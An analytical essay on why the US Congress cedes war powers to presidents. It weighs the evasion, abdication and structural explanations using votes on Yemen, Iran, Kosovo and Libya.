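Other reformers think Congress is mainly too slow. *A Different Approach to War Powers* (2026) proposes a constitutional amendment to let a special committee of Congress act quickly on presidential requests to use force. Failing that, each chamber could adopt rules to handle such requests faster. If Ely is right, speed alone will not help much, since Congress has never made full use of the fast track it already has.

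### Fisher's wider charge

Fisher, then a separation-of-powers specialist at the Congressional Research Service, agrees with Ely that Congress gave its war power away. But his explanation is broader, and he recommends almost the opposite reform.

Fisher dates the change to 1950, when President Harry Truman sent troops to Korea without Congress's approval. Truman asked congressional leaders whether he should present a resolution for them to approve, but Scott Lucas, the Senate majority leader, told him not to bother. Lucas had also told the Senate that he was willing to leave the matter "in the hands of the Commander in Chief". Fisher says he cannot imagine a purer form of abdication, by which he means giving others a power that belongs to you. Congress routinely delegates by setting a policy and leaving officials to fill in the details, but it set no policy on Korea.

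Fisher then shows Congress avoiding responsibility for spending as well. The Budget Act of 1974 was supposed to strengthen Congress by making it vote on a single overall budget. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan won control of that vote and used it to pass his own program, which Fisher doubts he could have done under the older, messier system. When deficits soared, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which used automatic formulas to make cuts that members did not want to choose. In 1996 Congress gave the president power to cancel individual items of spending. One supporter of the bill said its constitutionality was not really for Congress to determine, and another member was convinced that the Supreme Court would "save this Congress from itself". The Court struck the law down in 1998.

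Members of Congress even tried to avoid voting on their own pay. In 1967, Congress created a system under which raises took effect unless a chamber rejected them. When Reagan proposed a 51% raise in 1989, voters were furious, and both chambers rejected it. Congress then required a recorded vote on future raises.

Several of the evasion view's explanations do not apply to budgets, which involve no secret missions or battles begun before Congress can act. If Congress also gives away power over spending, the president's speed and secrecy cannot fully explain its loss of power. The comparison has limits, though. Fisher says that Congress has lost less of its spending power than of its war power, and some members backed the item veto because they wanted lower spending.

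Ely describes legislators who know what their job is but are afraid to do it. Fisher also describes many who have lost confidence in Congress or do not understand its powers. When someone asked Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, why he would hand spending power to the president, he answered, "Because we have loused it up". A rule that forces members to decide is a remedy for fear of blame, but it will not do much when members think the president should decide. In *Lost Constitutional Moorings* (2006), Fisher argued that judges, academics and journalists had also helped presidents to start wars on their own authority.

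### Was the 1973 law itself a surrender?

Fisher calls the War Powers Resolution an "abject surrender". In his view, Congress had the sole power to start a war and then passed a law that lets presidents fight for 60 to 90 days without its approval. Most accounts instead treat the resolution as a good law that presidents undermined.

The Senate's original bill was much stricter. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Declaring War*, it would have let a president act without approval only to repel or retaliate against an armed attack or to rescue endangered Americans, and he would have had to stop after 30 days. The House bill was weaker, and negotiators split the difference. Fisher thinks this kind of compromise is fine for a housing budget but terrible for deciding who can start a war. Senator Thomas Eagleton, an original sponsor, was so appalled by the result that he voted against it.

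Fifteen House members had also opposed the bill, in Fisher's account because it gave the president too much power. After Nixon vetoed it, they changed sides and supplied the decisive votes to override the veto. Many of them cared more about embarrassing Nixon than about their objection to the bill. Representative Bella Abzug said that an override would speed up his impeachment. To hurt Nixon, these members gave up some of Congress's power, which looks like abdication, although they were not avoiding a vote.

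Events in Lebanon in 1983 support Fisher's view of how the law works in practice. U.S. marines were dying there, but Reagan would not file the report that triggers the law's time limit. Congress passed a separate law that triggered the limit but also allowed the marines to stay for 18 months, which postponed the issue until after the 1984 election.

In 1998 Fisher and the political scientist David Gray Adler called for repeal in *The War Powers Resolution: Time to Say Goodbye*. Presidents would have to obtain approval before starting a war. In a real emergency a president could act first, but would then have to explain to Congress why this was necessary and ask for retroactive authorization. If the emergency was not real, Congress could impeach the president. Michael Glennon also argued for repeal, in a 1995 article for *War and Responsibility*, a University of Miami Law Review symposium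 on Ely's book.

Fisher and Adler criticize the text of the War Powers Resolution too harshly, since it disclaims any grant of new authority to the president. Their better argument is about the common misreading of its 60-day limit as permission to use force for 60 days without congressional approval.

Repealing the War Powers Resolution would not clearly improve matters. Truman went to war in Korea 23 years before it existed, so presidents did not need it to start wars. Without its time limit, the remedy for an unlawful war would be impeachment, which is much harder for legislators than an ordinary vote. Members who will not vote on a war seem unlikely to impeach a president over one.

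### Is silence a refusal or a form of consent?

Bobbitt accepts Ely's account of what Congress did in Vietnam but says that what Ely calls complicity looks more like Congress doing its constitutional job.

Bobbitt's argument starts from the text of the Constitution, which does not explicitly give anyone a power to "make" war. He thinks a declaration was never meant to be the step that starts a war. The framers expected the country to have no large standing army, and they limited army funding to two years at a time. A president who wanted to fight would therefore have to ask Congress for forces and money, and Congress would approve the war by providing them.

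Congress never declared war in the first war the United States fought under the Constitution, against France from 1798 to 1800. It created a navy, which the country lacked when the conflict began, and passed laws authorizing the fighting. President John Adams resisted calls for a declaration because it would have turned a limited conflict into a total one.

On this reading, the votes of 1965 and 1966 were consent, and the speeches disowning them had no legal effect. Bobbitt thinks Ely's emphasis on declaring war helps members mislead voters. The Tonkin Gulf Resolution was a joint resolution signed by the president, which made it as much a law as the War Powers Resolution, but Bobbitt heard former Senator George McGovern say on television that it was not a declaration of war and had no force of law. John Yoo, a law professor, later invoked the power of the purse in a much broader defense of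 presidential war.

Tom Campbell, a former student of Ely's who sued President Bill Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia while serving in the House, thinks this argument proves too much. In *Responsibility and war*, he points out that most American wars since 1973 have ended quickly, and that the Pentagon already has enough money to fight a short one. If voting for the annual defense budget counts as consent, Congress consents every year to any short war.

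Voting extra money during a war does not always mean approving the war either. Campbell, who was in the House when it considered such a request over Yugoslavia, recalls that members hardly discussed Yugoslavia. They argued that the bombing had used up so many cruise missiles that the United States might run short in a crisis in Korea. Judge Greene made the related point in the Dellums case that voting on a war already in progress is quite different from deciding whether to start it.

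Campbell is right that ordinary defense budgets do not authorize a war, but Bobbitt is right that Congress authorized the Vietnam War when it approved the 1965 funding request. That request was for one named war, and the president told members exactly what a yes vote would mean. Bobbitt thinks that the 1973 rule against reading authorization into a funding law could not bind later Congresses. But the rule hardly constrains a later Congress, which can approve a war in one sentence.

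Ely can be right about members' motives even where Bobbitt is right about the law, because members can consent to a war while refusing to be seen consenting. The disclaimers make little sense otherwise, since a member willing to take responsibility for the decision would have had no reason to disclaim it.

Bobbitt's solution depends on members behaving better. He proposes an unwritten rule, borrowed from the law professor Charles Black, that Congress will override any veto of a resolution against a presidential war. Members who had supported the president could stay away from the override vote. Congress did not override Trump's vetoes of the Yemen and Iran resolutions.

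Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser under Reagan, accepted that Congress lets presidents act and then blames them for failures, and he thought the Constitution was supposed to work this way. His view has some merit, because a president who expects to take all the blame has a reason to be careful. But if every legislator can say the decision was the president's, voters can remove only the president for a bad war.

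Congress may also influence a president without a recorded vote. Matthew Waxman (2024), in *War Powers Reform*, argues that congressional checks before and during crises work better than many reformers suppose. A president who expects trouble in Congress may drop a plan before anyone votes on it, and a count of recorded votes would miss this. Not every missing vote should therefore be treated as cowardice. Russell is harder to defend on these grounds, because he warned Johnson in private and the war grew anyway.

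## The view that vetoes, parties and bargaining explain the outcome

The structural view holds that veto rules, party loyalty and bargaining explain the outcome better than either branch's motives. The evasion and abdication views, by contrast, each blame one branch more than the other. If the structural view is right, a president who sincerely believed his lawyers and a Congress whose members were willing to vote could still have produced much of the same record.

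### Thirty-four senators

Under the 1973 design, a simple majority in each chamber could order U.S. forces home, which at full attendance meant 51 senators and 218 representatives. Since *Chadha*, a binding order has in practice needed two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber to override a veto, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives are therefore enough to keep a war going.

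Congress has run into this problem twice. In 2015 Saudi Arabia and its allies went to war against the Houthis in Yemen, and the United States helped by refueling their aircraft and sharing intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a joint resolution to end this help in February 2018. As the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Congress and the War in Yemen* (2022), the Senate set the resolution aside in March, after the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee promised hearings. In December, with famine threatening Yemen and senators angry that Saudi officials had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Senate passed it by 56 votes to 41. The House did not act before that Congress ended, so supporters started again in 2019, and both chambers passed a resolution.

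The second case followed the U.S. strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Senator Tim Kaine introduced a joint resolution to end any hostilities against Iran that Congress had not authorized, and both chambers passed it. LegiScan's *Votes* (2019) and *Votes* (2020) list the roll calls.

| | Yemen, 2019 | Iran, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate passage | 54–46 (13 March) | 55–45 (13 February) |
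| House passage | 247–175 (4 April) | 227–186 (11 March) |
| Trump's veto | 16 April | 6 May |
| Senate vote to override | 53–45 (2 May) | 49–44 (7 May) |
| Votes needed to override | 66 | 62 |
| Shortfall | 13 | 13 |

The House never voted on either override, because a vetoed measure returns first to the chamber where it began. If representatives had voted as they did on passage, the House would also have fallen short, by 35 votes on Yemen and 49 on Iran.

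In both cases, the majorities that passed the resolution would have been enough under the 1973 design, so it is hard to argue that Congress refused to decide. Congress even settled the dispute over whether U.S. forces were in hostilities in Yemen. The Trump administration maintained that they were not, but the 2019 resolutions defined in-flight refueling as hostilities, as Lawfare explained at the time.

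A skeptic might reply that because everyone expected a veto, senators could vote to end U.S. involvement in Yemen with little risk of actually ending it and being blamed for what came next. The roll calls cannot rule this out. In June 2026 the Senate adopted a nonbinding resolution on Iran and the next day refused, by 50 votes to 47, to take up a binding one, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 851* (2026), but the difference between the two votes is so small that absences could explain it.

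### Defending the party before the institution

The two-thirds rule does not explain why a president can count on 34 senators to sustain a veto. James Madison expected ambition to lead the members of each branch to defend that branch's powers. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in a 2006 article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, that political parties had broken this mechanism.

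In this view, a legislator's re-election, committee posts and policy goals depend much more on how the party does than on how much power Congress has. Members of the president's party who help defeat him over a war damage their own leader, while members of the other party gain by opposing him. Congress is therefore likely to check a president mainly when his opponents control it.

The House votes on Yemen come close to a natural experiment, because party control changed while the war, the president and the legal question stayed the same. In late 2018 the Republican majority voted twice to take Yemen resolutions off the fast track, the second time in the rule for debating a farm bill. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and in February it passed a Yemen resolution by 248 votes to 177.

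Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so overriding the Yemen veto would have required 20 Republican votes even if all 47 other senators had supported it. Seven Republicans voted to override. Republicans cast all 45 votes against overriding, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 94*. When Trump vetoed the Iran resolution a year later, he called it part of a Democratic strategy to win the November election "by dividing the Republican Party", the United States Institute of Peace reported.

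New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports the claim in its title with historical examples. Watergate, the 1975 investigation of domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings all set Democrats in Congress against a Republican White House.

The history of the 60-day clock fits this pattern less well. In every disputed case from Lebanon in 1983 to Biden's operations in Yemen, the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber. Divided government has clearly not been enough to make Congress enforce the deadline. These cases do not show that it makes no difference, however, because divided government has been more common than unified government since 1973. Somalia also fits the theory poorly, because Congress set a deadline for withdrawal in 1993, when Democrats controlled both Congress and the White House.

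The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that divided government has yet to produce a sustained defense of Congress's powers, and that disagreement within parties matters more than most accounts acknowledge. His cases are impeachments and domestic laws, but disagreement within parties also matters in votes on war. The Yemen and Iran resolutions passed the Senate only because seven or eight Republicans broke with their president. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Parties, not Powers?* (2021), part of a debate about air strikes ordered by President Biden, also calls the party argument somewhat overstated, because that argument treats politicians only as partisans.

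### Why no single member gains

Party loyalty explains why a president's allies protect him, but not why his opponents so often fail to protect Congress's power. The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell offered a reason in *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (1999). Congress's power is a collective good, which benefits all members whether or not they help to defend it. The burden of defending it falls on the members who do the work, and their voters usually care more about other things, such as local jobs.

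Suppose that a member could protect Congress's war powers with 1 unit of effort, and that success would bring benefits worth 100 units, spread evenly over all 535 members. Congress as a whole would gain 99, but that member would receive only 100/535, or about 0.19, and end up 0.81 worse off. A president who puts the same effort into defending the presidency keeps all 100. In general, if the benefit is *B* and the effort required is *k*, a president acts whenever *B* is greater than *k*, while a member acts only if *B*/535 is greater than *k*.

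In Moe and Howell's account, legislators would be better off with a strong Congress, and would accept one if someone else did the work. Ely, by contrast, argues that they gain from a weak Congress because it spares them blame.

The Senate's fast track helps with this problem because it lets a single senator force a vote with little effort, as Sanders and Kaine both did. Some members, like these two, also build national reputations on war powers, a personal reward that the simple model leaves out. That reward may explain why someone is usually willing to introduce the resolution even when there are too few votes to override a veto.

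### Can Congress always refuse the money?

The arguments so far assume that the result is a defect. John Yoo, who wrote legal opinions on war powers in George W. Bush's Justice Department, thinks the Constitution is supposed to work this way.

Yoo (2004), in *War, Responsibility, and the Age of Terrorism*, notes that the Constitution sets out step by step how to pass a law, make a treaty or appoint an official, but divides war powers between Congress and the president without describing a procedure for using them. The framers knew how to write such a rule, because they forbade the states to "engage in War" without the consent of Congress, but they did not write one for the president. Yoo adds that Britain fought eight significant wars in the century before the Constitution and declared only one before the fighting began. Parliament restrained the king by controlling funding, and Madison told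 Virginia's ratifying convention that the same power would be enough for Congress to check the president.

On this reading, wars result from bargaining between two branches that each have their own powers. Congress can refuse to fund a war, hold hostile hearings, block the promotion of officers or keep the armed forces too small for the wars it fears. If it does none of these things, it has made a choice that the Constitution allows. Yoo largely agrees with Ely about Congress's motives and compares its behavior to leaving a difficult regulation to an agency, but he sees no constitutional violation. He also doubts that more votes would produce better decisions, since staying out of a necessary war is a mistake too. He thinks collective action problems may stop Congress from expressing the views of the nation as a whole, and he sees this as a reason to trust the president more.

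Some judges have reasoned similarly. When members of Congress sued the Reagan administration over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, wrote that Congress had "formidable weapons" of its own, including the power of the purse (Devins 2009).

In his Senate committee testimony, *Exercising Congress's Constitutional Power to End a War*, Fisher (2007) rejects the idea that a president may start a war and continue it until Congress cuts off the money. Congress would presumably need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto of the cutoff, so a president could fight with the support of "one-third plus one" of a single chamber. Fisher finds nothing in the framers' writings or debates to support such a rule, and he quotes Thomas Jefferson's praise for moving the war power "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay".

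The two disagree partly because "refusing money" can mean denying a president new funds or taking away funds he already has. He cannot veto either chamber's refusal to provide new funds, but Congress has to pass a law to take existing funds away, and he can veto that law. Yoo points out that the 1991 Gulf War and the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq all required extra funds. Campbell observed that short wars usually do not. Even in a long war, the money often comes in a bill that also pays for the rest of the military, so members who want to stop the war have to hold up everything else. Congress can therefore bargain as Yoo describes over long and expensive wars, but it has much less to bargain with in short ones.

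### What Congress has won by cutting off money

Congress used this kind of bargaining in 1973 to end the bombing of Cambodia. U.S. troops had left Vietnam by the end of March, but American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia. In June Congress passed a bill that would have cut off funds for the bombing, and Nixon vetoed it. The House voted 241 to 173 to override, 35 votes short of two-thirds. But the government's financial year was about to end, and Nixon needed new spending bills. He and Congress agreed on a cut-off date of 15 August, which Congress wrote into two spending laws that he signed on 1 July, and the bombing stopped on that date.

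Ely thought Congress had accepted those last six weeks of bombing. But that summer, in a suit brought by Representative Elizabeth Holtzman, a federal judge held that Congress had not authorized it, because otherwise a president could conduct a war with the support of only a third of one chamber plus one vote. An appeals court reversed the ruling. The structural view can accept part of each position, because most members wanted the bombing to stop at once, but not enough to leave the government without money.

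In Somalia, by contrast, Congress held President Clinton to a withdrawal date he had already chosen, which is much easier than making a president withdraw troops he wants to keep in place. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Clinton promised to bring the troops home by 31 March 1994. Congress then put that date into the annual defense spending law, which also approved the use of combat troops to protect United Nations units until then. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* records that the Senate adopted Senator Robert Byrd's proposal for the deadline by 76 votes to 23.

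Opponents of the Yemen war turned to the same method. A president can veto a stand-alone resolution and lose little, but he needs the annual defense bill. The bill Trump signed in August 2018 made funding for refueling coalition aircraft depend on a certification that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were trying to end the war, ease the humanitarian crisis and protect civilians. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified this on 12 September, five weeks after a coalition air strike hit a bus and reportedly killed 51 people, 40 of them children. In November, however, the Pentagon announced that the coalition would do its own refueling. The defense bill for 2020 banned U.S. refueling for two years, and Congress later extended the ban for two more.

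Anderson counts these limits as a success for the coalition that had lost the override vote, since Trump had to accept them to get the rest of the bill. But the limits were modest. The ban codified a policy the Pentagon had adopted a year earlier. Negotiators dropped House provisions that would have ended all U.S. support for the campaign against the Houthis and stopped sales of precision-guided munitions for a year. When Trump signed the bill, he said he would apply the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief, which left him room to disregard it.

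A bargaining account would predict roughly this result. Congress also needs the defense bill, so it can win a limit only if the president would rather accept the limit than lose the bill, and if enough members would rather risk the bill than drop the limit. A ban on refueling easily meets both conditions when the refueling has already stopped, but an order to end a war the president cares about may meet neither.

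In *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007), the Congressional Research Service concluded that funding cut-offs had proven "much more efficacious" than the War Powers Resolution. That seems right, but Congress has mostly used cut-offs in the easier cases. Its first ban on ground troops in Cambodia became law in January 1971, six months after those troops had left. In 1970, the Senate voted 55 to 39 against a proposal to force a withdrawal from Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of Americans were still serving. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings* notes that Congress cut aid to South Vietnam only after U.S. forces had gone.

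Senator Jacob Javits, who helped write the War Powers Resolution, thought Congress could hardly cut off money while 500,000 troops were fighting for their lives. Fisher answers, as Ely did, that Congress can pay for a safe withdrawal. Fisher is right about the law, but the record suggests that most members have shared Javits's fear.

### Influence without a vote

Waxman claims that Congress restrains presidents without voting. Roll-call votes cannot be used to test this, so political scientists have looked for Congress's influence in data on how often presidents use force and for how long.

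In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse counted how often presidents used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. They compared these counts with how many seats the president's party held in Congress and how reliably its members voted together. Presidents ordered major uses of force more often when their party was stronger in Congress, but there was no such relationship for minor uses. A low count could reflect either a president's caution or a lack of crises, so they also collected thousands of newspaper reports of events abroad to which a president might have responded with force. A strong opposition in Congress made a military response less likely, and slower when it came.

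In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Douglas Kriner modeled how long major military operations lasted. Presidents ended them sooner when the other party was stronger in Congress, and when members held critical hearings or pushed measures to restrict the operation, even though few of those measures became law. Kriner suggests this is because criticism from Congress can turn the public against a war, which hurts the president politically. It can also persuade the enemy that the United States will soon leave, which makes the war harder to win.

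David Auerswald and Peter Cowhey tested the statute more directly in *Ballotbox Diplomacy* (1997) by comparing uses of force before and after 1973. They concluded that the later ones tended to be shorter, as one would expect if presidents were trying to finish before the deadline.

All three studies rely on historical comparisons, so other causes could account for part of what they found. When a war is going badly, members of Congress attack it and presidents withdraw from it, so hostile hearings may come before a withdrawal without causing it. The defeat in Vietnam and the end of the draft could have contributed as much to the change after 1973 as the new law did.

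Lebanon shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Eleven days after Reagan signed the 1983 law that let the marines stay for 18 months, a truck bomb killed 241 Americans serving there. Reagan announced in February 1984 that the marines would leave their positions, and the mission ended by the end of March, more than a year before the authorization ran out. Opposition in Congress had grown sharply by then, but the Lebanese army was also collapsing.

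Yemen provides more direct evidence. In April 2018 David Satterfield, a senior State Department official, told senators that their efforts had been "exceedingly helpful" in pressing for food and fuel to reach Yemen, because Saudi Arabia was hearing the same message from both branches. Officials have reasons to flatter the senators who question them, but Satterfield described a specific way the administration had used pressure from Congress.

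If these findings are right, Congress restrained presidents more than the record of missed deadlines suggests. But that doesn't show that the War Powers Resolution worked. Howell and Pevehouse's data begin 28 years before it passed, and the influence they describe comes from the parties' seats in Congress, which would matter without any statute. Only Auerswald and Cowhey's results suggest that the law itself had much effect.

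The influence also appears to depend on the size of the operation. *Delegating War Powers*, a law review article written before the Iran war of 2026, points out that Congress had authorized every major U.S. war of the previous 60 years, although each time it left the president to decide whether to fight. Presidents who expect a long and costly war have good reason to want Congress to share responsibility. They have much less reason to seek its approval for small operations, where Howell and Pevehouse found no sign that Congress's makeup mattered. Executive branch lawyers can also argue most easily that the statute doesn't cover small operations, such as the boat strikes.

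## Does Congress decide when it has a clear chance to?

Presidents and legislators each act partly on what they expect from the other. A president who expects Congress to tolerate an unauthorized war has little reason to ask for a vote, and members who expect him to ignore them have little reason to hold one. The war then continues past the 60-day limit, and Congress says little while the president's lawyers argue that the clock has stopped. The evasion view and the abdication view both predict this, so most of the record since 1973 cannot show which is right.

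Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president loses 4 points in delay and risk if he asks Congress for approval. If he evades, he loses nothing when Congress lets it pass and 10 points when Congress confronts him, so he evades whenever he thinks the chance of a confrontation is below 40%. Suppose also that members of Congress lose 1 point by confronting him and gain 5 if he backs down, so they confront him only if they think the chance that he will back down is above 20%. If the president sees a 10% chance of a confrontation and members see a 10% chance that he would back down, he evades, Congress stays silent, and each side concludes that it judged the other correctly. If the president had put the chance of a confrontation at 60%, he would have asked for approval. An outsider who sees only the evasion and the silence cannot tell whose low expectations came first.

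The views differ about what happens when one side loses its usual excuse. For example, Congress cannot blame secrecy when the facts are public, or say that nobody asked when the president has requested a vote.

| Situation | Evasion view | Abdication view | Structural view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president asks for a vote | Congress decides, one way or the other | Members delay, or hand the choice back to him | Members mostly vote with their party |
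| The facts are public | Members who dislike the war try to stop it | Members criticize the war but let it continue | His opponents attack the war and his allies defend it |
| No veto stands in the way | The majority acts on its opinion of the war | The majority still avoids a clear answer | The majority gets what it wants |
| The war needs new money | Congress refuses to pay for a war it opposes | Congress pays and disclaims the war | Congress trades the money for something it wants |

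These predictions are inferences from the three arguments, and people who hold those views would want to qualify them. The row on vetoes is the most useful. A veto protects a president from a law ordering him to stop, as it did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but the veto cannot explain why Congress fails to pass an authorization the president wants, or why Congress gives him money it could withhold.

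### Kosovo, 1999

On 24 March 1999 the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of the Serbian province of Kosovo. President Clinton reported to Congress on 26 March, which put the deadline at 25 May. He was a Democrat facing Republican majorities in both chambers. Clinton did not hide the war from members of Congress, who received briefings on it and watched it on television.

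At first, Congress voted early. On 11 March, the House voted 219 to 191 to approve sending peacekeepers to Kosovo, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 48*, but only to carry out a peace agreement that Yugoslavia then refused to sign. The Senate approved air strikes by 58 to 41 the day before they started, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00057*. Both measures were concurrent resolutions, so neither could become law.

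The House did not consider the air campaign itself until five weeks into the bombing. Representative Tom Campbell tried to make his colleagues choose by introducing one resolution that would have ordered a withdrawal and another that would have declared war. On 28 April, the House voted on both, along with a bill on ground troops and the Senate's resolution on air strikes.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
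|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | House | Bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorizes them | 249 | 180 |
| 28 April | House | Order U.S. forces to withdraw | 139 | 290 |
| 28 April | House | Declare war | 2 | 427 |
| 28 April | House | Approve the air campaign | 213 | 213 |
| 4 May | Senate | Set aside a resolution authorizing "all necessary force" | 78 | 22 |
| 6 May | House | Fund the war (first version) | 311 | 105 |
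| 18 May | House | Fund the war (final version) | 269 | 158 |
| 20 May | Senate | Fund the war (final version) | 64 | 36 |

A tied vote fails, so in one day the House had refused to declare war, to withdraw, or to approve the missions U.S. pilots were already flying. Leaders of both parties had expected the resolution to approve them to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 House Votes Point to Lack of Support for Balkan Action*.

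In the debate printed in the Congressional Record, members came close to stating Ely's theory themselves. Tom DeLay, the Republican whip, warned members to think hard before they decided to "take ownership of the bombing of Kosovo". Barney Frank, a Democrat who supported the bombing, replied that dozens of members seemed to oppose a withdrawal but "simply do not want to be blamed for staying in". He thanked Campbell for having "forced this House against its will to stop hiding".

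Frank was guessing at other people's motives, but the vote totals partly support him. At least 70 members must have voted against both withdrawing and approving the air campaign. Some of them had coherent reasons. Peter DeFazio, a Democrat, thought that leaving at once would wreck NATO and that the bombing had strengthened the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic, so he wanted a ceasefire and new negotiations. Dennis Kucinich, also a Democrat, feared that approving air strikes would satisfy the War Powers Resolution and free Clinton to send ground troops. Even DeLay's remark makes sense as ordinary opposition, because he thought the administration had started a war without planning beyond its first two weeks.

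Party loyalty explains much of the tie vote on the air campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *House Vote on Air War Bodes Ill for President, Analysts Say* reports that only 26 Democrats voted against the campaign, so the other 187 votes against it were Republican. But party loyalty explains the vote on withdrawal much less well. ProPublica's *House Vote 101* lists 127 Republicans in favor and 92 against. If nearly all of those 92 had wanted to stop a Democratic president's war, they could have passed the resolution.

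The Senate was no more eager to decide once the war was under way. Senator John McCain introduced a joint resolution authorizing Clinton to use whatever force he needed to win. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it qualified for special treatment under the War Powers Resolution, so the Senate could not leave it in committee. Senators voted 78 to 22 to table it, which disposed of it without a vote on its merits.

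### Was the money an approval?

Clinton had asked in April for about $6 billion to pay for the war and help refugees. Congress could have refused without facing a veto. House Republicans instead proposed $12.9 billion, adding spare parts, recruiting and other military spending they had wanted anyway. The final law also included relief for Central American countries hit by hurricanes. Clinton signed it on 21 May, four days before the deadline, and the bombing continued for about two weeks after the deadline.

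The administration's lawyers advised that month that the 1999 law counted as authorization, and they published their reasoning in the Justice Department's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000). The obstacle to their argument was section 8(a) of the War Powers Resolution, which requires a statement of authorization that the 1999 law did not contain.

Like Bobbitt, they argued that Congress can approve a war by paying for it and that section 8(a) cannot bind later Congresses. They thought section 8(a) could help interpret an unclear law, but that this law was clear. It gave over $5 billion mainly for one named operation. It also required Clinton to report on the forces he planned to send through 30 September, which would have been odd if the operation had to end in May. The secretary of defense had told a House subcommittee that the money would sustain the current rate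 of strikes until 30 September. Representative Pete Stark, an opponent, had warned that voting for the money would give Clinton the authorization he needed.

The argument is weak in claiming that the law was clear. Three weeks earlier, the House had failed to pass a one-sentence resolution authorizing the air campaign. The vote totals imply that at least 90 members who voted against that resolution then voted for the first version of the funding bill. Some said they were backing the troops and not the policy, and Representative Porter Goss told the House that the debate was about money. Congress also knew how to write the sentence that section 8(a) requires, because it had put one in the laws on Lebanon in 1983 and the Gulf War in 1991. A federal judge who dismissed Campbell's lawsuit wrote in a footnote that the funding was not an authorization under the statute, though he did not have to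 decide the point.

Whatever the law's legal effect, members knew it would let the bombing continue past 25 May, and a majority voted for it. The House behaved much as it had over Vietnam, which makes Kosovo strong evidence for the abdication view. The party split and the extra military spending that Republicans obtained give some support to the structural view. The evidence for the evasion view is weaker. Clinton never asked for authorization and his lawyers stretched section 8(a), but they could do so only because Congress had provided the money.

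### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign in Libya to stop Muammar Qaddafi's forces from killing civilians. President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours, and the 60th day fell on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command, and U.S. forces mostly refueled allied aircraft and supplied intelligence. They also struck air defenses and fired missiles from Predator drones, and they continued operations after 20 May.

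Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, explained why to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that four features of the operation, taken together, kept it from being the kind of "hostilities" that Congress had in mind:

- U.S. forces had a limited mission, supporting allies who were protecting civilians under a United Nations resolution.
- They faced little danger. No American had died, and there had been no real exchanges of fire.
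- With no ground troops in Libya, the fighting was unlikely to grow into a larger war.
- They were using limited force, a small fraction of what the United States had dropped on Yugoslavia in 1999.

Koh conceded that he might have reached a different answer if any of the four had been missing. The record of 1973 gave him some support. Asked at a House hearing whether "hostilities" was too vague, Senator Javits agreed that it was and said that the decision would be the president's. Koh also cited Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where earlier administrations had not accepted that the clock applied even though Americans had died in combat. Critics regard those cases as evasions too, which makes them awkward precedents.

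A larger problem with the argument is that the House committee had meant "hostilities" to be broader than "armed conflict." When Senator Richard Lugar pressed this point in writing, Koh (2011) answered in *Questions for the Record* that U.S. forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. The administration was therefore arguing that its forces were in an armed conflict but not in hostilities, as the Trump administration later did about the boat strikes. Koh replied that the committee had never explained what it meant by either term.

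Some of the government's own lawyers rejected his argument. *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith, 2011) discusses a New York Times report on the dispute. Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer, told Obama that the operation involved hostilities and that he had to end it or scale it back. Koh and Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, told him it did not involve hostilities. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel collects the views of other departments and writes an opinion, which a president can overrule but seldom does. This time the White House asked Krass for her views informally, along with the other lawyers', and Obama chose between them.

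Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, thought that Krass and Johnson had clearly read the law correctly. He also thought the procedure was bad, because a president who decides a legal question himself is likely to find that the law permits his policy. This is among the best examples of evasion, because Obama had advice from the office that usually settles such questions, and the clock would have worked had he followed it.

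### Two refusals on one day

Congress had its chance to respond on 24 June. The House first rejected a resolution to authorize the operation for a limited period by 295 votes to 123, with 70 Democrats and 225 Republicans opposed (ProPublica, *House Vote 493*). It then rejected a bill to restrict the operation's funding by 238 votes to 180 (Voteview, *112th Congress > House > Vote 491*).

At least 100 members therefore voted against both. Again, some of them may have been consistent. According to the New York Times' *House Deals Obama Symbolic Blow With Libya Votes* (2011), the second bill would have stopped missile strikes and other direct combat but allowed refueling, intelligence and rescue missions. A member who wanted the United States out of Libya entirely could have thought the bill approved too much. Even so, the House denied Obama its approval and then left him the money to continue.

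The president's veto power does not easily explain either result. Obama wanted the authorization, and the bill to limit funding failed to win even a simple majority. Party does not explain the second vote either, because Republican leaders supported the bill and 89 Republicans voted against it.

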